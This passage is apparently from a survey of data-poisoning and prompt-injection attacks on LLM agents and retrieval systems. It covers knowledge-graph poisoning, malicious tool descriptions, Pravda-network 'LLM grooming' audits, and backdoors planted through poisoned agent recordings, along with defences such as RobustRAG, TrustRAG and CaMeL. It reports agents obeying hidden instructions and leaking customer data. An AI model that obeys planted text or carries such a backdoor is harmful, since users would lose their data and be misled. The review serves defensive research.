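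They demonstrated six attacks on the real graph. In one, they added nodes for three functions, one that receives user requests, one that cleans the input, and one that queries a database, and linked them in that order. The cleaning function didn't exist in the software. Before the change, the agent said it couldn't confirm any protection against SQL injection. Afterwards, it followed the links and concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated. When the researchers also let it search work records that didn't mention the function, it reasoned that such records don't include every code change.

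To measure how often this works, the researchers gave nine models a tool that returned the poisoned data and asked whether SQL injection was mitigated. The models accepted the false claim in all 269 valid trials. This count includes six hedged answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without them, its rate would be 80%. A repeat with a real database gave consistent results. The researchers then varied the conditions for three of the models.

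| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude entry with a suspicious name | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasonable name, but other warning signs | 32% | 30% | 15% |
| Convincing entry | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Convincing entry, open-ended question | 3% | 7% | 55% |
| Convincing entry, plus a code search that contradicts it | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The 100% result depends heavily on the question. The attacker had planted the exact fact needed to answer a yes-or-no question, and the agent had nothing else to check it against. When the researchers asked for a general analysis of the function's security, the models mostly hedged. The researchers consider yes-or-no questions more common in practice. The last row comes from at most ten trials per model, but it fits the results of *Poisoned Playbooks*, in which agents rejected false advice when they could check it.

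The models also resisted planted content that was plainly dangerous. In another attack, the graph presented insecure code as the company's standard practice, and the models accepted it at most 20% of the time.

GPT-5.1 never accepted the false claim when the researchers pasted the data into the user's message, but always did when a tool returned the data. Tests that paste poisoned data into a prompt can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

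The attacker needs permission to write to the graph. In the system tested, agents connected through a shared account with write access, so any of those connections could be used to change the graph. Giving agents a read-only account blocks this route, but an attacker could still use the process that loads new data. Added nodes are easy to delete once someone finds them, and the researchers removed all 19 of theirs. Changes to an existing node are harder to spot. Even when the models received snapshots from before and after such a change, they accepted the false version at least 96.6% of the time, because software records also change for ordinary reasons.

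### Ordinary malware and attacks that need the model

Some of these are software supply-chain attacks, which existed long before agents and in which people unknowingly install a component that contains malicious code. Others work only if a model acts on what it reads. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the attack would still work if the model ignored all the planted text.

| Attack | Would it still work? |
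|---|---|
| Malicious code in a TrapDoor package or a skill's script | Yes, once something runs the code |
| Fake prerequisite in a skill | Only if the user installs it instead |
| Hidden instructions in CLAUDE.md | No |
| Poisoned tool description | No |
| False entries in a knowledge graph | No |

Guo and colleagues describe an example of the first kind, a skill called math-calculator containing code that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Nearly the same code had appeared in a malicious Python package, and the main difference was the address it connected to.

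Fake prerequisites are harder to classify. Guo and colleagues write that prompt injection is nearly absent from the skills they collected, most of which have a fake prerequisite, but they use one of these skills as their example of prompt injection. Both labels are defensible. The malware is ordinary, but the agent installs it because of a sentence in the instructions, much as a person might after reading a phishing email.

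How much an attacker gains from a poisoned tool description depends on where the server runs. Microsoft rejected a report from Shaikh and Montaruli about its AutoGen framework, arguing that the attacker must already control the MCP server, which AutoGen's documentation treats as trusted. This argument is reasonable for a server installed on the user's own computer, because its code can often read the user's files without a model's help. It is much weaker for an online server, whose code never runs on the user's computer, because the description can give the attacker access to files and tools that the server couldn't otherwise reach.

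Oracle Poisoning needs no malicious code, but it may not be specific to AI. A human analyst who queried the same graph might also accept the invented function, though Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this.

The distinction also affects which scanners work. Guo and colleagues compared 12 detection tools. The malware scanner VirusTotal ranked first when they counted only skills found in public, but near the bottom on their full benchmark, which has many more attacks written as instructions.

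## Planted text that can reach a model through both training and retrieval

A page on the public web can reach a language model through a search tool that fetches it while the model is answering a question, or through a crawler that copies it into the training data of a later model. In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew where they had planted their texts, but someone who gets a false answer from a commercial chatbot usually can't tell whether it came from the weights or from a page the chatbot had just read. The remedy depends on which it was, because blocking a page from search doesn't change the weights.

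### The Pravda network and two conflicting audits

The Pravda network's roughly 150 websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. This led the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, to suspect that the network writes for language models rather than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". Any crawler or search engine can pick up Pravda's pages, whereas a "Summarize with AI" button reaches only the assistant of the visitor who clicks it.

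The network became widely known through NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% rebutted it and 18.2% did neither. Answers that repeated a claim with only a note of caution counted as repeating it. Fifty-six answers (12%) linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

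Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, four times each from Manchester and from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% linked to Pravda. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which he had not done, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim or tried to get the chatbot to produce it. The second audit also covered fewer chatbots. It took place about six weeks after NewsGuard's report, so some companies may have blocked the sites by then.

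Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", subjects on which little reliable text exists. Their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, never produced a Pravda link. Nearly all the links came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared for all kinds of questions.

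That doesn't follow for retrieval. In PoisonedRAG, a planted text competed only with the few texts closest to the same question, so a flood of articles should work best on subjects few others have written about. A data void explains how planted text gets retrieved, but someone may still have planted it on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues have a better argument about intent. They argue that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover the subject, so it doesn't seem to be aiming at the voids, though they accept that they can't rule this out. A user who asks about the Armenian laboratories gets the same result whether or not Pravda aimed at the void.

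### Telling the weights from live search

News reports of the first audit confused the two routes. Meduza (2025) wrote that Pravda's articles had influenced chatbots by getting into their training data. NewsGuard itself mentioned "retrieved data" in its opening sentence and saturating training data later on.

One of NewsGuard's examples must have come from search. A chatbot repeated a claim that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, far too soon for a developer to have trained a model on that article and released it.

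Most answers have no such clue. The tester sees a question, an answer and perhaps some links, which are weak evidence of where the answer came from. In the Harvard audit, Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and cited Pravda in none of them. Those answers could have come from its weights, from other pages, or from a guess. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Even when an answer includes a link, the model might have made the same claim without it.

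A tester who controls the search tool could separate the routes by asking the same questions many times under different conditions. Let $F$ be the share of answers that assert the false claim. Then, roughly,

$$\text{effect through search}=F_{\text{on}}-F_{\text{blocked}} \qquad \text{effect through weights}=F_{\text{off}}-F_{\text{invented}}$$

$F_{\text{on}}$ is the share with normal search, $F_{\text{blocked}}$ the share with the network's pages removed from the results, and $F_{\text{off}}$ the share with no search. The last term is needed because a model without search may guess or accept the question's premise. To measure how often this happens, the tester keeps search off and also asks about equally plausible false claims that nobody has published. If the model accepts those just as often, its false answers are no evidence that it learned from Pravda. This test is hard to run on ordinary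 chatbot websites, which don't always let the user switch search off.

GDI tested blocking on a small scale. Banning a list of 191 sites cut the number of Claude's answers with a listed site in the search results from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). With so few answers, this could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if unlisted sites carried the same claims.

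When a model's weights are public, researchers can test it for memorised text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has no chat training, with the opening sentence of known articles. The model completed a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, had copied that article at least 17 times. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation's site, but the model reproduced none of the text tested from it, so a page's presence in the archive doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it.

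This test can't yet settle the question for Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The test would also miss any claim that a model absorbed without memorising an article. Common Crawl held 37 articles from Pravda's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that they will "almost certainly" skew future models. The 250-document experiment suggests that a tiny share of the training data can affect a model, but its trigger appeared in no clean text, whereas claims about Ukraine compete with a great deal of honest reporting.

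There is better evidence that state media can change a model's answers through its weights. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Such text made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one open training set. The Chinese state meant it for human readers, so it isn't grooming, but the experiment shows that grooming could work this way. The effect would probably be weaker if the same documents were scattered through pretraining instead of added at the end.

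### What the 2026 audits found

The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), used 6,000 questions generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports a smaller audit in which the think tank Demos tested claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. GDI asked only about data voids.

| Audit | Questions about | Answers | Result |
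|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, often in loaded wording | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, in neutral wording | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims that mainstream media don't cover | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim |
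| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Propaganda themes and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched propaganda, even on propaganda themes |

The choice of questions seems to matter most here. GDI's 70% also includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. The share that presented the claim as true was about 20% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 34% for Mistral Large. Those shares are still high, but they apply to questions few people ask, such as whether Russia had taken a particular village.

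Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, looked at the sources AI assistants cite instead of the claims they make. They collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But Pravda accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were to openly state-run media and institutions. The answers were generally factual.

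These hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't be the whole explanation. The researchers mainly blame how assistants choose sources in each language, partly because the rate didn't rise before the vote. A covert network of 150 sites seems to have added little to the content from Russia's official media that was already reaching the answers.

### Recordings of agents as training data

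Developers also train agents on recordings of other agents. A strong model, the teacher, works through thousands of tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a smaller and cheaper model, the student, on the recordings. Each recording lists the teacher's input and action at each step. Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to take the same action when given the same input, just as pretraining makes a model more likely to produce the next token in its training text.

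Suppose the teacher opens a web page with a hidden instruction to send the user's details to an attacker's server, and obeys. The recording now contains a pair in which sending the details is the correct response to that page, and the next model is trained on it like any other pair. The prompt injection, which would normally do its damage within one task, ends up in that model's weights.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls this environment poisoning and tests it on τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer service for an online shop, and on WebArena, where an agent does tasks on websites. In τ-Bench, the attacker put the injection in the result of a tool that appeared to log compliance. In WebArena, the attacker put it in the page's code, and in neither case did the attacker edit the training set directly.

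| | τ-Bench (Qwen 2.5 7B) | WebArena (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Poisoned samples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Tasks with a data leak, before training | 17% | 41% |
| Tasks with a data leak, after training | 100% | 92% |
| Tasks completed, before training | 23% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed, after training | 44% | 16% |

A developer who looked only at completed tasks would be pleased with the poisoned model.

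The leak rates before training matter because the researchers tested the students with the same injection that the teacher had encountered. They showed that training made the students far more likely to follow a command that they already sometimes followed. The attacker still has to expose the trained agent to that text, for instance when it returns to the same website.

In a separate test, they created a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger by putting poisoned recordings directly into the training set. In the shop, 40 poisoned samples had no effect, 80 caused leaks in 1% of tasks, and 100 (2.5% of the data) caused leaks in 97%. On the web, the attack needed 225 samples to have any effect, and 454 (1%) caused leaks in 99% of tasks.

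Filtering the recordings helped only a little. In the WebArena set-up, other models had already labelled each recording with a goal and thrown out those that made little sense. Boisvert and colleagues then ran four safety models over the remaining data. The best caught 69% of the poisoned web samples without flagging any clean ones, which would leave about 380 poisoned samples. The researchers point out that this is more than the 225 at which the effect began in another test, but that test used a different trigger, so 380 might do a lot of damage or very little. In the shop, no filter caught more than 21% of the poisoned samples, and the best one also flagged half the clean data.

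Further training didn't remove the backdoor either. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a poisoned shop agent for finishing tasks. Its completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, but its leak rate stayed above 99%. An agent that leaks a customer's data still gets the full reward if it completes the order.

The experiment leaves open how often a real teacher would come across an attacker's page, and whether it would obey the instructions injected there. The web teacher was Llama 3.1 70B, and newer models may resist injections better. If a teacher ignores the injection, training on the recording presumably teaches the student to ignore it too.

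To undo the damage, the developer has to find the bad recordings and repeat the fine-tuning from a copy of the model that wasn't trained on them, which takes much less computation than repeating pretraining. The recordings can also do harm without any training. EHRAgent uses its own past runs as examples to copy. A system that did this and also trained on those runs could pick up the same bad action through both retrieval and training.

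### Systems that kept learning after release

Attackers exploited systems that learn from their inputs long before anyone trained agents on recordings. The cases that Vassilev and colleagues list include Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and updated in real time from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to retrain its filter to let later malicious emails through. In the third case, VirusTotal's malware classifier learned from newly received samples. Someone submitted many slightly different samples from one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which made the service misclassify that family.

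The memory systems in MemoryDojo updated a store of text after each session, and these older systems updated their weights in much the same way:

$$\theta_{n+1}=F(\theta_n,\,X_n)$$

If each version of a system is trained on what the previous version took in while running, an attacker only has to supply some of that input, which takes no more access than sending an email or a chat message. Developers create the same loop when they train each new agent on recordings of the last one, or when they train on web pages that people wrote to influence chatbots.

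Tay's loop took minutes or hours, so its attackers could quickly try again, unlike someone poisoning pretraining data. The speed also helped Microsoft, because Tay's corruption was public and obvious within a day. A developer gets no such warning from a student agent that leaks data only when it encounters one particular text.

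## Defences: RobustRAG's vote and the protection of memory and tools

An operator can try to keep planted text out of a system or limit what it does once inside, and researchers have mostly worked on the latter. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 135 papers published up to April 2026. Of the 64 papers on attacks, 42 involved planting material in the corpus, but only 4 of the 56 papers on defences dealt with protecting the corpus itself. Many of the other defences act after retrieval, when the planted text may already be in the top k.

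### A vote among separate answers

In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the retrieved texts together, so one planted text can change how it treats the others. The CorruptRAG attack did this with a text that described the correct answer as outdated. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed the defence RobustRAG, which removes this influence. The model answers the question once from each retrieved text, without seeing the others, and the system combines the answers.

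The simplest case is a multiple-choice question, where the system can count votes. Each text gets one vote, or none if the model finds no answer in it. Let $V_a$ be the number of votes for the right answer before an attack and $V_b$ the number for its strongest rival. An attacker who controls at most $m$ of the $k$ texts can change at most $m$ votes. At worst, all $m$ move from the right answer to the rival:

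$$V_a'-V_b'\;\ge\;(V_a-m)-(V_b+m)\;=\;(V_a-V_b)-2m$$

The right answer still wins if it led by more than $2m$ votes before the attack, whatever the attacker writes. With $k=10$ and $m=1$, it needs a lead of at least three. If six texts support it, three support the rival and one has no answer, the worst result is 5 to 4. With $m=3$, it needs a lead of at least seven. Eight votes to one is enough, because the worst result is again 5 to 4, but eight to two could end in a tie.

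This rule covers an attacker who can replace any of the retrieved texts. An attacker who can only add texts is weaker, because $m$ new texts push out the $m$ lowest-ranked honest ones and leave the rest in place. Xiang and colleagues therefore count only the $k-m$ texts that are sure to remain, and require a lead of more than $m$ among them. With $k=10$ and $m=3$, a result of 5 to 1 among the top seven texts is safe even if the bottom three contained no answer.

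Most questions to a chatbot aren't multiple-choice, and a simple count would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. For free text, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and drops those that appear in too few. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords alone. In the tests, a keyword had to appear in two answers out of ten, so a single planted text couldn't introduce a new word by itself. It could still bring a word found in only one of the other answers up to that threshold. The researchers certified a question only if the model answered correctly from every set of keywords that an attacker could produce.

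Certified accuracy is the share of questions that pass this test. The table gives the results for ten retrieved texts, one of them planted by an attacker who knows everything about the system.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, no defence, no attack | Accuracy, RobustRAG, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple-choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B, short answers on recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
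| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, short answers on recent news | 65% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 59% | 54% | 37% |

Certified accuracy is a minimum, and real attacks did less damage than it allows for. When the researchers injected an instruction for the news questions, Llama 2 answered 1% of them correctly without a defence and 64% with RobustRAG. With three planted texts out of ten, Mistral 7B still had a certified accuracy above 50% on the multiple-choice questions. Allowing the attacker to replace texts lowered that model's certified accuracy from 71% to 59% for one text out of ten.

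### Where the vote fails

Some questions can only be answered by combining several texts. If one text names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither text is enough to answer "Where was the film's director born?" on its own. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single text can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into simple steps.

In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, where many questions need more than one text. With no attack, it answered 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% to 82% for undefended systems. The two smaller models' accuracy fell by 17 and 24 percentage points on HotpotQA, but by only 7 to 12 on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at least 25 points on all three datasets, so separating texts that need to be read together can't be the only reason for the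 losses.

An operator can put several texts in each group to recover some of this accuracy. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, groups of three removed a loss of 7 points. But ten texts then make only four groups, and one planted text spoils a quarter of the votes. (The separation should also have a benefit. InceptionRAG's false answer follows only from two planted texts read together, so a model that reads them separately shouldn't reach it.)

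The guarantee also disappears if the attacker controls enough of the texts. A lead can't be larger than $k$, so the $2m$ rule can protect a question only if $k>2m$. With five texts, three planted ones are enough to remove the guarantee. In PoisonedRAG, planted texts often filled all five places, which left no genuine text to support the right answer.

Zhou and colleagues measured the decline on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are attack success rates at the answer stage. TrustRAG, in the last column, is their own defence.

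| Planted texts per question | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 2% |

Xiang and colleagues expect few planted texts, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of a search engine's top results. This assumption is reasonable for popular subjects but much less so for data voids, where a network of 150 websites may have published most of the available material.

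### Odd wording and rephrased questions

Older defences look for signs that a text is unusual, such as high perplexity, the measure Souly and colleagues used for gibberish. Zou and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against PoisonedRAG and found that any threshold strict enough to catch most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. GPT-4 had written the false passages, and each black-box text began with a question in normal English. Zhou and colleagues found a similar overlap between planted and clean texts.

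The incoherent text of the white-box attack should be easier to detect, and some results support this. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a perplexity filter cut the success rate of white-box PoisonedRAG from 100% to 6%, but left the black-box version at 64% in one test and 98% in another. At a different setting, the white-box texts still succeeded 94% of the time.

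Another defence rephrases the user's question before the search. A text containing a copy of the original question may then no longer rank first. "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" might become "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?" Zou and colleagues found that this lowered the black-box attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The drop is small because a rephrased question must keep its meaning, and retrievers match meaning. *UniC-RAG* (2025) gives this as the reason its attack kept working after rephrasing. Confundo's designers trained their attack on reworded questions.

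Removing duplicate texts did not reduce PoisonedRAG's success, because GPT-4 had worded each malicious text differently. Zhang and colleagues, who designed CorruptRAG, report that adding correct texts cut PoisonedRAG's success to as little as 1%. However, this defence requires the operator to have correct texts for the question already, and an operator who has them has little need for it.

### FilterRAG and TrustRAG

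Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noticed that PoisonedRAG's texts are crowded with words from the question and the false answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved text $d$, then calculates

$$\text{density}(d)=\frac{\text{occurrences in } d \text{ of words similar to the question or that answer}}{\text{number of different words in } d}$$

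and discards the text if the density is 0.2 or more. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, this cut the attack's success from 86% to 3%. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 83% for a system that had never been poisoned.

With GPT-4 on MS MARCO, lowering the filter's threshold to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 84% to 62%, because the filter removed too many clean texts. Raising it to 0.5 let the attack succeed 54% of the time. The test also favoured the filter. Each question came with two planted texts and two clean ones, and the system needed only two to answer from, so a perfect filter always left enough clean texts.

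Edemacu and colleagues tested FilterRAG only on PoisonedRAG, not against an attacker who knew about the filter. Such an attacker could try padding the text with unrelated words to lower its density. A more basic problem is that the filter measures how directly a text answers the question, and honest texts can be direct too. The false sentence "On Fridays the Harlow library closes at 3 p.m." has the same density as the same sentence with the correct time.

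TrustRAG works in two stages. Texts written to give the same false answer to the same question tend to have similar vectors, so the first stage sorts the retrieved texts into two clusters and looks for a suspiciously tight one. It also compares the texts' wording, to avoid throwing out legitimate texts that share a cluster with a single planted one. In the second stage, the model writes out relevant information from its training, compares this with the remaining texts, discards what conflicts, and chooses the more reliable source.

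Clustering does little against a single planted text, because there are no other planted texts to group it with. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, one PoisonedRAG text succeeded 39% of the time with no defence, 35% after the first stage, and 4% after both. Nearly all the protection came from the second stage, which relies on the model's own knowledge. But GPT-4o could answer 76% of these questions without retrieval. On facts the model doesn't know, such as this month's opening hours, the second stage has little to compare the planted text with.

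Zhou and colleagues tested harder attacks, in which the planted texts varied in style and reasoning, and these succeeded at most 9% of the time. Their tests didn't include texts that an attacker had optimised to avoid forming a cluster.

### How the filters did in 2026

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, tested several defences against poison of the kind Confundo produces, on five sets of 50 questions. These are the average attack success rates at the answer stage:

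| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Rephrasing the question | 28.2% |
| TrustRAG | 26.0% |
| RobustRAG | 14.3% |

TrustRAG, which had easily beaten RobustRAG in its designers' own tests, made almost no difference here. Yu and colleagues were also promoting a rival defence, and they used only 50 questions per set. But neither TrustRAG nor RobustRAG had been tuned for this attack, which makes the test closer to what an operator faces.

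The choice of poisoned test texts may explain some of the good early results. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reviews 21 published evaluations of such defences and records how each one made these texts. Some used texts that contained the target question word for word, which a filter can easily detect. TrustRAG's paper describes texts without the question, but according to the review, its released code leaves the question in.

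A low attack success rate can also hide mistakes that a defence introduces. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compares answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. The defences blocked some attacks, but they also led the system to give the attacker's answer to some questions it would otherwise have answered differently. The ranking of the defences changed with the definition of a successful attack, for example whether an answer had to endorse the false claim or only mention it.

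Newer defences have been tested against attackers who know about them. *ShieldRAG* (November 2026) filters the retrieved texts, drafts several candidate answers from the rest, and searches again for evidence about each candidate. The paper reports competitive results against attacks that took the filter into account. It leaves to future work an attacker who adjusts the poison after seeing the system's final answers, or who also plants texts for the second round of searches. Neither attack would require unusual access, because anyone who can use a public chatbot can see its answers.

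All five defences that *DenialRAG* tests likewise start after the poison is in the corpus. Checking texts before they enter is easier when the corpus is small and orderly. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) protected 60 military rules, each belonging to one of three categories. Their planted rules mixed the vocabulary of all three so that the retriever would fetch them for almost any command. The detector picked up on this mixture and kept every planted rule out of the model's context. An attacker who stuck to one category might get past it, but would probably reach fewer commands. A web search engine has no such neat categories to check texts against.

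### Tracing a wrong answer and deleting its source

If prevention fails, an operator who has logged which texts the retriever fetched can trace a bad answer back to the planted ones. Removing one text and asking the question again can reveal a lone planted text. If five planted texts agree, removing one doesn't change the answer, so the operator has to test texts in groups or have a model judge which ones support the false answer. After a deletion, lower-ranked texts move up into the top k, and some of those may also be planted, so the operator has to repeat the search until the retrieved texts are clean.

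*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* automates this kind of repeated search. In three of its tests, PoisonedRAG attacks succeeded every time before the clean-up, and 0%, 6% and 12% of the time after it. With RobustRAG, the same three attacks still succeeded 50% to 82% of the time. Tracing wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean texts in tests with three GPT models. It reduced the success rate more than the perplexity filter did for the two black-box attacks, but less for the white-box one, where tracing cut the rate to 12% and the filter cut it to 6%. Tracing starts only after someone has noticed a wrong answer, and people who already received that answer may have acted on it.

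Deletion works well for a corpus, but it leaves traces of an attack in an agent's memory. In the invoice example, the thief's account number stays in a saved note, and later notes may record that the agent paid that account, which makes it look like an established supplier's. Yang and colleagues found this kind of spread in every system they tested. Deletion also doesn't recover the stolen money.

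To follow that spread, the operator needs a record of which texts were in the agent's context when it wrote each note. Deleting every note that could have drawn on the forged email, directly or through another note, removes too much, because most of these notes will be harmless. Restoring a copy of the memory from before the email arrived is simpler, but it loses everything useful the agent has saved since.

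### Source labels and checks before saving

The record that helps with clean-up can also help prevent damage. The software can attach a source label to every text that enters the context and keep it attached when the agent saves a note. Suppose level 2 means the clerk or the operator, level 1 the company's own records, and level 0 anyone outside. A cautious rule gives each new note $y$ the lowest level among the texts the agent used to write it:

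$$\ell(y)=\min_{x\,\in\,\text{inputs}(y)}\ell(x)$$

If the agent copies an account number from an email into a note, the note gets level 0, even though the agent wrote it while working for the clerk. When the next invoice arrives, the payment tool can reject any account number below level 1 until the clerk confirms it.

The software has to enforce this rule, because a model that only sees the label may ignore it. Yu and colleagues found a similar problem when they told a model to look for contradictions among the retrieved texts and disregard suspicious ones. Attack success fell only from 34% to 24%. In the remaining cases, the model noted the contradictions in its reasoning but still endorsed the false claim.

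Labels can also be wrong from the start, because the software would label the request behind a "Summarize with AI" button as the user's own. A strict rule also quickly becomes a nuisance, since an assistant that reads email all day will produce mostly level 0 notes.

Defences can also screen notes before an agent saves them to memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares poisoned memory to stored cross-site scripting, a web attack in which malicious code gets into a site's database and runs whenever someone loads the affected page. Ordinary indirect prompt injection is more like reflected cross-site scripting, which works only in the visit that delivers it. Web developers defend against the stored version by checking what goes into the database and neutralising what comes out. Before saving a note, an agent could similarly check whether the user wanted it, whether it came from outside, and whether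 it changes something sensitive, such as a payment address or a rule about whom to trust. The agent could save harmless notes without asking and show the user the rest.

Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection don't protect an agent's memory from poisoning. A sentence such as "The caterer's new account number is 4417" contains no instruction for these defences to detect, and an agent told to keep useful information has good reason to save it.

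A check before saving can catch a note the user never asked for, but it can't detect a false account number from the text alone. Verifying the account number requires a second source, such as a call to the caterer on a phone number the company already had.

### CaMeL: data that can't choose the action

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to make injected instructions harmless without detecting them. One model, the planner, receives the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a short program for the task. A second model extracts values from outside text and can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

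For the clerk's request, the program might find the caterer's latest email, have the reading model extract the amount and account number, and pass both to the payment tool. In symbols,

$$P=M_{\text{plan}}(q),\qquad v=M_{\text{read}}(o),\qquad \text{action}=P(v)$$

where $q$ is the request, $o$ is the email, $P$ is the program and $v$ holds the extracted values. The attacker controls $o$ and so can change $v$, but $P$ is fixed before either model reads the email. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, no line of the program does that, and the reading model has no means of doing it. Before the payment, the software can also apply a rule like the one for labels and reject an account number that came only from an email.

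This protection depends on the planning model reading only trusted text. But the model needs the tool descriptions to write its program, so a poisoned description from a malicious MCP server would reach it. The host can store a hash of each description the user has approved and block the tool if the description changes. That would stop a rug pull, but not a description that was malicious when the user approved it.

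The design does not protect against a false value of the expected kind. If a visitor asks when the library closes, the correct program searches the corpus, extracts a closing time and reports it. If that time comes from the planted sentence, the answer is wrong even though the program has not been hijacked and has taken no forbidden action.

Yu and colleagues built Cordon-MAS to apply the same separation to RAG and added a check on the facts themselves. One model reads the retrieved texts and reduces each to short claims. An auditor then gives each claim $c$ a risk score:

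$$R(c)=I(c)\,\big(1-S(c)\big)$$

$I$ measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and $S$ is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with it. The system rejects any claim scoring above 0.65. It also checks whether the surviving claims are enough to answer from, and the model that writes the answer receives only those claims.

In the tests where TrustRAG had let 26% of attacks through, Cordon-MAS let through 2.1%, partly by declining to answer. Even without an attack, it answered only 60% of questions, and 40% on HotpotQA, where evidence is spread across texts. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, close to the undefended system's 53%, so most of the questions it declined were ones the undefended system would have got wrong. On one set of scientific claims, it let through 2% of attacks in the main test but 26.5% in a second sample of 100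 questions, so the overall 2.1% is less stable than it looks.

The researchers then attacked their own system with planted documents that supported one another. The false claims passed the auditor 70.3% of the time and got through the whole system 63.3% of the time. Agreement between documents is the auditor's main evidence of truth. An attacker who can plant several documents can create that agreement, which is also why RobustRAG's vote fails.

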